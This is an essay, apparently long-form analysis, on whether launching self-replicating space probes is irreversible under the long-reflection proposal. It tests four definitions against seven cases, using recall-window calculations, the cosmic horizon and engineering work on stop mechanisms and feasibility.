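# Is launching self-replicating space probes irreversible? A test of four definitions

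## The long reflection and why probe launch is its standard example

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or more, in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before taking large-scale steps it cannot undo. A small group of philosophers, most of them then at Oxford, developed the idea in the late 2010s within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Their usual example of a step that should wait is spreading to other stars. The sharpest version of this example is launching a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. Whether such a launch is irreversible may depend on what the word means, since people use it in at least four senses.

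### The proposal

Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord's plan has three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that. In the passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces, the aim of the long reflection is a final answer to which kind of future is best. If moral questions have no true answer, the aim becomes whatever people would converge on after ideal reflection or, if they would not converge, the best conciliation among the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord imagines the holders of rival views striking deals and dividing the galaxies between them. People can act before the process is complete, but Ord asks that they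 be confident enough about the broad shape of their goal before each bold step that might fix a large part of the future.

William MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, gave a more vivid description in a 2018 podcast interview, which Felix Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* before criticizing it. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, with extinction risk close to zero and technology far beyond the present, while nobody does much about "moving to the stars". He favors waiting because even thoughtful people make serious moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, and MacAskill infers that people today probably hold some similarly mistaken views without knowing which. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent restatement, applies this argument to space, suggesting that settlers who left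 a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them and that settlers who left today might take factory farming.

The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the reflection should last, and they differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guesses centuries or more, the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill, in a different interview, perhaps a million. These are guesses, based on the idea that even a long delay would use up little of civilisation's possible future. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up a thousandth of one percent of that time, and a million years would use up a tenth of one percent. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests the reflection could be much shorter, because with AI doing much of the thinking, a few years might achieve more than a thousand years of unaided human effort. It also reports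 that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan.

### Why the example is a probe

The most careful early statement of the long reflection is in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute (2019), then a research centre at Oxford. The institute raised the possibility that humanity ought to go through a period of reflection lasting "perhaps tens of thousands of years" before making an irreversible decision of immense importance. Its only example of such a decision was whether to attempt to spread to the stars. The institute listed the need for this period as an open question for researchers and did not endorse it.

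A society that decides against leaving this century can reconsider in the next, but it may not be able to reconsider once it has left. Waiting does put some galaxies permanently out of reach, since the expansion of space keeps carrying them past the cosmic horizon, the distance beyond which nothing sent from here can ever arrive. Probes make the asymmetry between leaving and waiting extreme. People on a crewed ship can change their minds, and a colony that depends on supplies from home has to heed the people there. A probe needs neither crew nor supplies, it may travel so fast that little could catch it, and a single group could launch one without anyone else's consent.

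Many writers call a self-replicating probe a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. He showed in the late 1940s that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself, including the instructions for building the next. In 1980 Robert Freitas sketched a design in which a starship would carry a seed factory of about 443 tonnes to another star. The factory would multiply over some 500 years, and the resulting industry would build new starships. In the same year the physicist Frank Tipler argued that such probes could explore the whole galaxy in under 300 million years, and he took their absence from the solar system as evidence that no other intelligent species exists in the galaxy.

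A single launch can have very large effects because the probes copy themselves. If each probe builds two more, the thirty-seventh generation numbers over 130 billion, about one for every star in the Milky Way by the lower estimates. Nobody at home has to approve, pay for or even know about any launch after the first.

### Where the line runs

Billions of people will have to eat, build, raise children and do research throughout the long reflection, and the research is much of its purpose. So somebody has to decide which acts may go ahead and which must wait. Under the proposal, the answer depends on whether people can undo the act. This rule is attractive because it seems neutral. People who disagree about what is valuable can still agree to keep the question open, provided they can apply the rule without settling their disagreement.

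Suppose a society entering the long reflection sets up a protecting authority whose only power is to block irreversible acts. It may not tax, plan or educate, and it may not stop an act merely for being foolish or cruel. Ord favors similarly limited, though less minimal, institutions, guessing that humanity could best reach security with the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. With a mandate as narrow as the authority's, what it may block depends almost entirely on how "irreversible" is defined.

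Taken literally, "irreversible" covers almost everything. Nobody can unsay a sentence or unburn a barrel of oil, and every birth changes who will live later. An authority that used the literal sense could forbid anything it liked, and so would govern everything, whatever limits its founders wrote down. Under a very narrow definition, the authority would keep to its mandate but protect nothing. If an act is irreversible only when undoing it would break a law of nature, the authority might have to allow the launch of a probe because a faster ship could, in principle, still overtake it.

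The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. If the authority wrongly bans a harmless project, people lose time, but a later generation can lift the ban. Wrongly permitting a probe may be impossible to correct, because one launch is enough. This seems to be a reason for the authority to refuse whenever it is in doubt, but wrongful bans accumulate over 10,000 years. A society that has lived under such an authority for hundreds of generations may have settled how to live without ever having debated it, so the authority's caution could itself close the future it was set up to keep open.

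### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is more or less what would happen. In a 2021 essay, excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion that Stefan Schubert opened, Hanson observes that irreversible change is common. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard, if not impossible, to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, enough to count as world government. People would also grow used to a static world and come to think it proper. And if ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

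One of the weaker answers in that discussion is that the alternatives are worse, such as an AI that destroys humanity or a runaway drift of values among edited copies of human minds. Another participant points out, in effect, that humanity should have dealt with those dangers before the long reflection begins. A better answer to Hanson's worry about feasibility is that most of human history was static by modern standards, though this won't persuade someone who dislikes static societies. Part of the dispute is about values. Hanson, who joined the discussion, prefers even an unconstrained economy of brain emulations (software copies of human minds) to a reflection that never ends, and doubts that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve such a future.

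A better reply narrows the proposal so that only acts that might be major irreversible mistakes have to wait. People may still do what they are already very confident is good, and they may do minor things without asking. Nobody then has to police fashion, trade or family life, and there is much less need for a world government, because a probe launch is a single event with an identifiable culprit. This answers perhaps half of Hanson's complaint. The drift he describes is made up of minor choices, so each one would be allowed. If an authority allows them all, the society at the end of the reflection may no longer be able to choose what the society at the start could have chosen. If it tries to stop them, Hanson's objection about world government still holds.

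Stocker's main objection is that the long reflection is supposed to start once humanity is safe, but becoming safe may require momentous, irreversible decisions. In Stocker's clearest example, removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is exactly the kind of question the reflection was meant to consider. Human enhancement raises the same difficulty, since MacAskill allows that the people reflecting might have augmented minds. The EA Forum Wiki states the criticism more generally and includes space colonisation among the decisions humanity may have to make to become safe.

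Space belongs on that list because a disaster confined to one planet cannot wipe out a species that lives around many stars. Anyone who thinks most of the danger is local therefore has a reason to leave early. Kao, in a short forum comment, treats colonisation as a possible route to security and suggests that travellers reflect on the way, since they will be in transit for thousands of years or more. This suggestion has some merit for a crew that can stop or turn round, but it doesn't help with a probe that has no crew and whose builders fixed its goals before departure.

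Defenders can answer Stocker in part by accepting a low risk instead of requiring none. *What is existential security* quotes Ord as saying that security does not require reducing the risk to zero, and that aiming for zero might backfire. A society that accepts a low risk can presumably leave more of the drastic measures untried, but nobody knows whether it can leave all of them untried.

A second answer drops the requirement that reflection finish before expansion begins. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, finds it plausible that humanity should start expanding before the reflection is over, and quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suspects that reflection may continue into the deep future, taking up new questions as they arise. This may well be more realistic, though it makes the protecting authority's job harder. A flat ban on leaving the solar system is easy to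 apply, but once some departures are allowed, the authority needs a definition good enough to tell which launches to permit.

Stocker also points out that a group may cheat because it expects to gain more by reaching the galaxy first than by waiting for everyone to finish thinking. The more likely it seems that somebody will cheat, the less anyone gains by waiting, which makes cheating more attractive. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce the wait. *For A Deep Reflection* envisages a reflection of a few years, which would considerably reduce the pressure to cheat, and Stocker considers a version in which a gigantic computer finds the answer in days. But somebody would first have to build the computer, and humanity could take a disastrous turn in the meantime.

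A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raises a different objection. Long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world, so moral reflection should continue alongside expansion without delaying it much. This is a sensible argument for experiments that people can stop, so it supports launching probes only if people can recall them.

Finally, Stocker doubts that there is a single answer to find, arguing, after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that real goods can exclude one another, as the civic ideals of Athens and Sparta did, and that no amount of thinking will combine them. Ord already allows for this by proposing conciliation as a fallback. If anything, permanent disagreement strengthens the case for holding back probes in particular, because a faction that launches early takes what the others might have bargained over.

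### Four definitions

Almost all of these disputes depend on which acts the protecting authority may stop, and four definitions of irreversibility are serious candidates for the rule. On the physical definition, an act is irreversible if the laws of physics rule out restoring the earlier condition or reaching what was sent away. On the reachability definition, an act is irreversible to the extent that it leaves people less likely to reach, or further from, some state of the world they could have brought about before. On the option-value definition, an act is irreversible if it commits people now and so prevents them from using what they would have learned later. On the social-entrenchment definition, an act is irreversible if it produces lock-in, meaning that some feature of society that was open is now very likely settled for the long run.

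## What a launch changes, and how long it can be undone

To apply any of these definitions, the authority has to know what a launch changes, when, and what people at home could still do about it. Engineers first build a launcher. The probe then departs, cruises, arrives at another star and makes its first copy, and the copies spread. The probe affects almost nothing around it before it arrives. If somebody destroyed it halfway, the only lasting effects would be spent energy and drifting wreckage. But people lose the different ways of stopping a probe at different times, and they lose some of them before it arrives.

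### Building the launcher

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how humanity might send probes to every galaxy within reach. The plan starts with dismantling Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mines, which throw rock into orbit, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to the mines, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if turning rock into working collectors takes five years, Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of machines around the Sun that captures much of its light and powers the electromagnetic guns or lasers that fire the probes.

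The part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this figure by pointing to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. Most of the launch mass is needed to stop the probe at its destination. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket weighing about 31 tonnes. To stop it from 99% of light speed, a fission rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter, so the faster designs assume better engines.

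| Launch speed | Engine for stopping | Launch mass | Farthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time for the swarm to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column covers probes to every galaxy in the row. Each galaxy gets two probes at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, where a speck of dust can destroy a probe. The six hours in the title are therefore for the worst of the three cases, but they also depend on the tiny payload. With a 500-tonne payload, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the upper limit based on Freitas's 1980 design, supplying the energy would take between about 900 and 11,000 years.

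The plan depends on two broad assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest points are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. Ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. The intergalactic figures are therefore uncertain. A trip to a neighbouring star at a tenth of light speed places far lower demands on the engine and the shielding.

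Building the launcher is the easiest stage to interrupt, since it takes decades and visibly uses up a planet. Nobody could launch a probe secretly today either, because a single 35-tonne probe at half light speed carries about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, most of what the world now uses in a year. A finished swarm would supply that energy in less than ten microseconds. As the total supply of energy grows, Armstrong and Sandberg expect small groups with a strong wish to leave to come closer to being able to launch on their own. People would want a swarm for many reasons besides launching probes, so the visible building stage may be over before anybody has decided to launch one.

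### The recall window

Once the probe has left, people at home can send a signal after it, or a faster ship. The signal travels faster, so it sets the outer limit. Suppose the target is at distance L and the probe travels at a steady speed v. The probe arrives at time L/v after launch. A signal that leaves home d years after launch arrives at time d + L/c, where c is the speed of light. The signal gets there first if

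d < L(1/v − 1/c).

The right-hand side is the recall window, the time after launch during which people at home can send an order to stop that will reach the probe before it arrives. The window is 1 − v/c of the flight time. It lasts for nine-tenths of the flight at a tenth of light speed, and a hundredth of the flight at 99% of light speed. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.25 light years away, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away.

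| Probe speed | Recall window, nearest star | Recall window, Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 38 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 4.25 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.8c | 13 months | 625,000 years |
| 0.99c | 16 days | 25,000 years |

The time available to undo a launch starts running when the probes leave, even if no one notices. If a group secretly launches probes at 0.99c and the authority finds out three weeks later, the window for the nearest star has already closed.

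The recall window is even shorter if the reason for recalling the probe comes from the probe itself. Suppose the probe reports a fault at time t after launch, when it has travelled a distance vt. The report takes vt/c to get home, and the reply takes another L/c to reach the target. The reply gets there before the probe does only if t is less than the original recall window divided by 1 + v/c. For a probe going to the nearest star at half light speed, the fault must appear in the first 2.8 years of an 8.5-year flight. At 0.99c, it must appear in the first eight days.

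There is more time to recall a probe sent to a distant galaxy than one sent to a nearby star. Even at 0.99c, the window for Andromeda is longer than the 10,000 years that MacAskill imagined for the whole reflection. This helps only if the probe can receive the signal. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probe packs into a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts, to avoid dust, which leaves little room for an antenna. A signal sent after it would also arrive stretched to about fourteen times its original wavelength. A recallable probe, one built to obey an authenticated order to stop, therefore needs a receiver that works for the whole flight, and its builders have to accept the extra mass.

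A probe can still be stopped after it arrives, because it needs time to build anything. If a stop order reaches it before it sends out its first offspring, there is only one site to shut down. Freitas allowed 500 years for this stage. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) cites an estimate of about 40 years for putting a new system's resources to use. For a fast probe to a nearby star, this period matters far more than the recall window. With Freitas's factory, people at home would have about five centuries to send a stop order instead of sixteen days.

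### Catching up with the spread

Suppose the order misses even that deadline, and the probes are now spreading outward at an average speed v, counting their stops. At time t after launch the edge of the settled region is vt from home, while a signal that left d years late has covered c(t − d). The two are equal when

t = cd/(c − v).

Since v is less than c, the recall signal always catches up eventually. If the probes spread at half light speed and the signal leaves home a century after launch, it reaches the edge 200 years after launch. The edge is then 100 light years out and encloses roughly 17,000 stars. If the probes spread at 0.99c and the signal leaves 10,000 years after launch, it reaches the edge a million years after launch, when the edge is well outside the Milky Way.

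Slow copying makes the probes much easier to catch. Probes that travel five light years at a time at a tenth of light speed, and spend 500 years copying themselves at each stop, advance at less than 1% of light speed on average. A signal sent 1,000 years after launch would catch them about nine years later.

On its way out, the signal also passes every star the probes have already settled. If space did not expand, the signal would eventually reach every probe, however late it was sent. A recallable probe stops when it receives the order, but whatever it has already dismantled stays dismantled. A fixed-purpose probe continues even after receiving the order, because it pursues built-in goals and ignores later instructions.

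### What the cosmic horizon changes

The expansion of space is speeding up. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the cosmic horizon at about 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. A signal sent next year will fall about one light year short of that, and about three more galaxies will be out of reach by then.

A signal that leaves too late may never catch the probes. A probe that gets a single push to 99% of light speed can eventually reach a distance of 13.3 billion light years. Light can reach about 15.4 billion, on the slightly older measurements that Armstrong and Sandberg used. Because of this gap, home has roughly two billion years to send an order that will eventually overtake the probe. If the probes stop along the way to regain speed, they get closer to light's limit, and the deadline falls to about 150 million years. Either deadline leaves ample time for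 a society that spends 10,000 years reflecting.

Replies are a more serious problem. Ord points out that a ship travelling at close to light speed passes a halfway mark, about 8 billion light years out, after which neither it nor any signal from it can ever get home. People could order a probe beyond that point to stop, but they would never learn whether it had. Orders also have a deadline. To reach a galaxy 13 billion light years away, an order must leave home within about four billion years. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the Local Group will be cut off from everything else.

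None of this applies inside the Local Group, because gravity holds its galaxies together against the expansion. A signal sent at any time can reach a probe that stays in the Milky Way or goes to Andromeda. The horizon also depends on the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that the limits will need to be recalculated if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

### Sending a ship

A fixed-purpose probe doesn't follow later orders, so to stop it, somebody has to reach its target first or fight it after it has settled. Sandberg assumes that fighting would rarely be worthwhile, since the defender could destroy the resources before the attacker took them.

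Getting there first is a matter of arithmetic. A probe leaves for a target at distance L at speed v₁, and a faster ship leaves d years later at speed v₂. Sandberg shows that the ship arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

This equals the recall window when v₂ is the speed of light. A ship is slower than that, so it always has less time than a signal. If the probe left for the nearest star at a tenth of light speed, a ship traveling at half light speed could leave up to 34 years later and still get there first. If the probe left at 0.99c and the ship can travel at 0.999c, the ship would have to leave within about two weeks.

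Longer distances favour the pursuer. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A pursuer can also collect resources before setting out, which lets it launch at a higher speed. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe at 0.83c to a destination 200 light years away, where it arrives after 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55c and would need 361 years. But if the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years collecting resources nearby, it gets there first, after 214 years in the best case.

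Dust and radiation limit how fast any probe can usefully travel. If the first probe is already travelling at that limit, no later ship can overtake it. The horizon can then make the escape permanent. Sandberg notes that a group with enough of a head start, in time or distance, can settle places its pursuers can never reach, even if they travel faster. For probes travelling at almost the speed of light, a thousand-year lead would put about 3,000 galaxies beyond the pursuers' reach, based on Ord's figure of three a year. That is less than a millionth of the reachable galaxies, but it is enough for a group that only wants to escape.

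Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, examine the same contest as a problem of law enforcement. They think competing groups will most likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand en masse to claim whatever they can, and that mass expansion could also prevent anyone else from escaping. In the earlier study, Armstrong and Sandberg say this would involve sending "police probes" to most of the reachable universe before any fugitive could get there. The protecting authority's surest way of dealing with escaped probes would therefore be to launch far more of its own, which is what it exists to prevent, so it would do much better to stop a launch before departure.

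### Copying errors and stop mechanisms

The recall calculations assume that a recallable probe's descendants are recallable too. But the instruction to obey a stop order is data that each generation has to copy. A probe with a damaged copy would behave normally until the order came. Then all the others would stop, and it would continue without competition.

The engineer Alex Ellery has done most of the recent work on this problem. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery 2022) describes a scheme in which each machine builds two more per generation and the older machines keep building too. After 24 generations there are about 424 billion machines, enough to cover the Galaxy. To keep the expected number of failures below one, the chance of a broken stop instruction must be below about one in 400 billion per copy. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations,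 because each site fires probes directly at a huge number of targets. Damage therefore has less time to build up from parent to offspring, but any of the billions of copies could still go wrong.

Error correction can greatly reduce the risk. In the simplest scheme, the machine stores each bit three times and uses the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority has about a three-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, and better codes improve on this. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, relies on error correction and generation limits to answer two objections. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that such probes would multiply without stopping, consume the Galaxy within 150 generations and then turn on one another. Kowald has argued that errors would instead accumulate until the probes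 stopped working. Ellery's answer is reasonable, but it applies only to designs so far, since nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw rock.

Error correction also preserves whatever the builders put into a probe, good or bad, whether that is the ability to be recalled or a fixed purpose.

Ellery's generation limit is modeled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a living cell divides, until the cell stops dividing. Each machine has a tail of blank memory cells. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one memory cell from its tail, and its offspring get the shortened version. Copying ends when the tail runs out. A tail of 13 memory cells caps the population at about 1.5 million.

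The weak point is another counter, which limits each machine to two offspring per round. If it fails, the machines copy themselves uncontrollably, as cancer cells do. As a last defense, Ellery proposes a stored computer virus that scrambles a machine's control system if it starts on a third offspring. He concludes that a safe design needs several such layers. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he doubted that runaway copying was a realistic danger, partly because machines can spread only as far as resources allow. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, think a replicator would probably wear out after a finite number of copies.

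A generation limit works without a signal, even if nobody is left at home to send one. But it brings nothing back, and the builders have to choose the limit before launch. If people later decide that 13 generations was too many, they can do nothing about it unless the probes also accept commands.

### Whether anyone can build one

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (July 2026), Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, argues that most writers on these probes skip the hardest part. He starts with ore. On Earth, people concentrate metals with the help of gravity, water and air, but an asteroid has no air or running water and hardly any gravity. Smelting also needs a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace.

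The probe must also be able to make its own parts. Engineers call the share of its parts that a machine can make its closure. A 1980 NASA study assumed 90 to 96%, with the rest supplied from Earth. Marinko objects that the missing few percent are the most difficult parts, such as computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulated wire. The probe must also still work when it arrives. At speeds close to today's, the voyage would take tens of thousands of years, and nobody has observed a machine aging in space for much more than 50.

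The opposing argument is that much of the work is already under way. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) reports 3D-printed electric motors, a key component of any machine that builds other machines, and describes a way to print simple computing circuits from materials that most star systems should contain. But a printed motor is a long way from a probe that can print its own factory, and Ellery writes in his paper on generation limits, also from 2022, that his group had not yet printed active computing devices.

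In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepts some of the solutions that readers of his essay offered. Carbon is common in asteroids and comets, so a probe could get the raw material for plastics there. Magnetic fields can hold molten metal without a container, although extracting metal from its oxides still needs a lined furnace. Marinko now thinks the lining problem might take a decade or two of research to solve, but he has no answer for the chips.

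Some readers pointed out that living things copy themselves without any of this equipment. Marinko replies that life does this by tolerating enormous error, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years. A probe that copied itself this way would be more like the seed of a new biosphere, and nobody could predict what it would become. If he is right, the biological route avoids the factory problem by allowing the copying errors that Ellery wants to eliminate.

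Marinko doesn't claim that physics forbids self-replicating probes, so his doubts leave much of the test intact. The recall window depends only on speed and distance, and it applies to any spacecraft, whether or not it can copy itself. The same is true of Sandberg's pursuit condition and the cosmic horizon. If replication proves impossible in practice, probes can't spread by copying themselves, and one launch couldn't be enough to take a galaxy. A slow probe built with near-present technology would have a recall window of almost its entire voyage, but its receiver, like the rest of the probe, would have to last for tens of thousands of years.

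In an intermediate case suggested by one reader, a factory ship carries a stock of the parts it cannot make and goes from star to star, building probes that do not copy themselves. Marinko likes the idea and points out that the stock sets the number of copies. If a 450-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy uses 18 tonnes of parts from home, so a ship carrying 180 tonnes of them can make at most ten copies. A faulty counter cannot override this generation limit, because the fault would not give the factory the ability to make parts such as chips. If later copies need more parts from Earth, people there can also end the expansion by refusing to send them.

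## The test cases and the verdicts a good definition should give

Probes differ in whether they copy themselves, obey later orders and use what they find, so the protecting authority might want to treat some launches very differently from others. Seven cases separate these features and provide the same test for each definition.

### Testing a definition by cases

People usually test a definition on cases where they are already confident of the answer. In an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded with a plucked chicken. The definition had separated people from animals well enough until then, but it relied on a feature that had little to do with being human. A definition of irreversibility can fail in the same way. A rule against burning fuel would stop a dangerous probe, but also every airliner. The definition has to give the right verdict for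 the right reason, because the authority will have only that reason to guide it in a case nobody foresaw.

Confident verdicts can also be wrong. If a definition explains six verdicts well but conflicts with the seventh, it may be better to give up that verdict. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the point where a person's principles and verdicts agree after revisions to both.

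The verdicts concern whether the authority may stop an act, not whether people would ordinarily call the act irreversible. Few writers on the long reflection have discussed cases like these individually, so most of the expected verdicts are inferences from their arguments.

| | Case | Expected verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A one-off craft such as Voyager 1 | Allow | Fixed point |
| 2 | A fixed-purpose probe | Block | Fixed point |
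| 3 | A recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Contested |
| 4 | A waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | Contested |
| 5 | Launches by many groups with different values | Block | Fairly firm |
| 6 | Building the launcher without using it | Allow | Contested |
| 7 | Not launching while distant galaxies pass out of reach | Allow | Firm among supporters of the reflection |

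### The two fixed points

Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977. Space Daily's *Voyager 1's signal now takes more than 23 hours to reach Earth* reports that it moves at about 17 kilometres per second and has kept to the same outbound path since it passed Saturn in 1980. EarthSky's *Voyager 1 1 light-day from Earth* (2026) reports that most of the instruments on Voyager 1 and its twin, Voyager 2, no longer work. Engineers can still exchange messages with Voyager 1, but no command could bring it back, and no existing craft could fetch it. However, it takes nothing that anyone might later want. Voyager 2 will pass 1.7 light years from the star Ross 248 in about 40,000 years without affecting anything there.

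With the fixed-purpose probe, any moral mistake in its builders' goals would spread with its copies, and nobody could correct it. Anyone who would allow this launch has probably given up on the long reflection and so sees no need for an authority to protect it.

### Probes that take orders

A recallable probe may have the same goals and destination, but it stops when people at home tell it to. The mathematician Martin Barlow described a fairly complete design in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012). His probes travel at a hundredth of light speed, first to between 10 and 100 of the nearest stars. Each builds a factory over about a thousand years, reports what it finds and sends out more probes. Every colony takes instructions from the one that founded it, so orders from Earth can pass outward from colony to colony.

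Barlow also planned for the possibility that nobody on Earth is left to give an order. Every hundred years the first colonies would ask Earth whether to continue. If a thousand years went by without a yes, they would tell all the others to build no more probes. This is safer than waiting for a stop order, because silence would have the same effect as one. Suppose the outermost probes are 10,000 light years away when humanity dies out. The colonies' order would reach them about 11,000 years later, and at Barlow's speeds they would have advanced only about another hundred light years.

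Barlow expects the probes to use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system, so a recall would leave most of the system much as they found it. That is a good reason to allow the launch. The main reason to hesitate is that the recall may fail. Copying errors could damage the recall mechanism, and Barlow admits that a probe that can accept updates is more vulnerable to computer viruses. A group able to forge an order could turn a recallable probe into a fixed-purpose one.

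The waiting probe instead takes control of a system's resources and, by default, leaves them alone until those at home decide what to do with them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) described a similar strategy in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* to explain why humanity sees no aliens. They suggest that older civilisations may have expanded, secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will approach its lowest possible temperature. The same energy could then do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing.

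This may not be a good reason to wait. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) argues that a civilisation capable of reversible computing, which avoids most erasure, gains nothing from dormancy until it has taken control of and fully exploited all the matter it can reach. If so, the owners of waiting probes would have no physical reason to wait, only a wish to finish reflecting, which might fade.

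During the wait, Sandberg and colleagues would leave autonomous machines in place to stop invaders, younger civilisations and impatient members of the owners' own civilisation from wasting the resources. One plausible task for these machines is to prevent anyone else from launching self-replicating probes for large-scale settlement. Each settled system would then have something like its own protecting authority, which the people living there could not vote out. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they write that, if nobody can renegotiate the plan once it is under way, it may be rational to make sure at the start that people can still act on other theories of value.

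The short story *A table beside the evening sea* shows how much a waiting probe can receive after launch. A lightweight probe reaches another galaxy and receives by signal the software that was too large to carry, including a far more intelligent version of its own mind. Within a few years of the upgrade, industry covers the planet. For such a design, the protecting authority would have to watch the transmitter as closely as the launch site.

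Supporters of the long reflection could reasonably disagree about such a probe. It leaves open how the resources will be used, and it can hold galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. But it may settle who chooses, especially if Sandberg is right that holders could destroy their resources before anyone took them. A probe that obeys only its builders gives them a galaxy to bargain with, so it is much harder to accept than one that obeys an institution representing everybody. The probe may also find life at its destination. For a system with complex life, one of Barlow's options is to report, do nothing and await instructions, which seems the least a waiting probe should do.

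### Many launches, an unused launcher and no launch at all

Suppose a hundred groups with different values each launch probes, and each group can recall only its own. Each launch is recallable when considered alone, but a group that recalls its probes leaves the stars to its rivals, so no group has much reason to recall first. The groups also have reason to launch early, as Stocker warned, and a comment on *To reduce astronomical waste* points out that even a faster probe may come too late, because others will have taken the surrounding space. The colonies might also go to war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) examines the philosopher Phil Torres's argument that the risk of catastrophic conflict is serious enough to make delay desirable in itself, and "the longer the delay, the better".

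Most supporters of the long reflection would want the authority to stop these launches, because afterwards humanity could no longer choose a common plan or negotiate over untouched space. The verdict would differ if the groups had agreed on their shares beforehand, as in the deals Ord imagines. The case is a useful test because an authority that examines launches one at a time might approve all hundred.

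Building the launcher seems less harmful by comparison. It uses up Mercury, but it takes nothing outside the solar system, and people would want the energy anyway. It may, however, give the builders control over every later launch before they have sent anything. According to the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, a power far behind the leader on Earth could overtake it by starting a Dyson swarm. Those who think this likely would want the authority to act earlier.

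The last case is doing nothing, which a good definition should not condemn. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a reflection of 10,000 years would put about 30,000 galaxies permanently out of reach, fewer than one in half a million of those reachable now. Supporters of the reflection have to accept this loss because their proposal consists largely of waiting, and the authority could prevent it only by ordering launches, which it has no power to do. People who think humanity should settle as much of the universe as possible may reject this verdict. For everyone else, the case counts against any definition that condemns every choice involving a permanent loss, however small.

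### Why launch looks like the decisive act

The authority has to draw its line somewhere between mining Mercury and filling the galaxy. Caleb Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) gives an argument for drawing it at the edge of the solar system. The book surveys ways settling space could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, including factory farming on new planets, totalitarian colonies and the mistreatment of digital minds. It argues that nobody should carry out an act now if four conditions hold: the act is effectively irreversible, it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions, and people could postpone the act without giving up comparable benefits.

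Replying to a reader of the summary of *The Case Against The Stars*, Peppiatt gives examples of effectively irreversible projects: sending microbes to seed life around other stars, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching von Neumann probes. The argument excludes settlement within the solar system, which Peppiatt thinks people may be able to govern more reliably.

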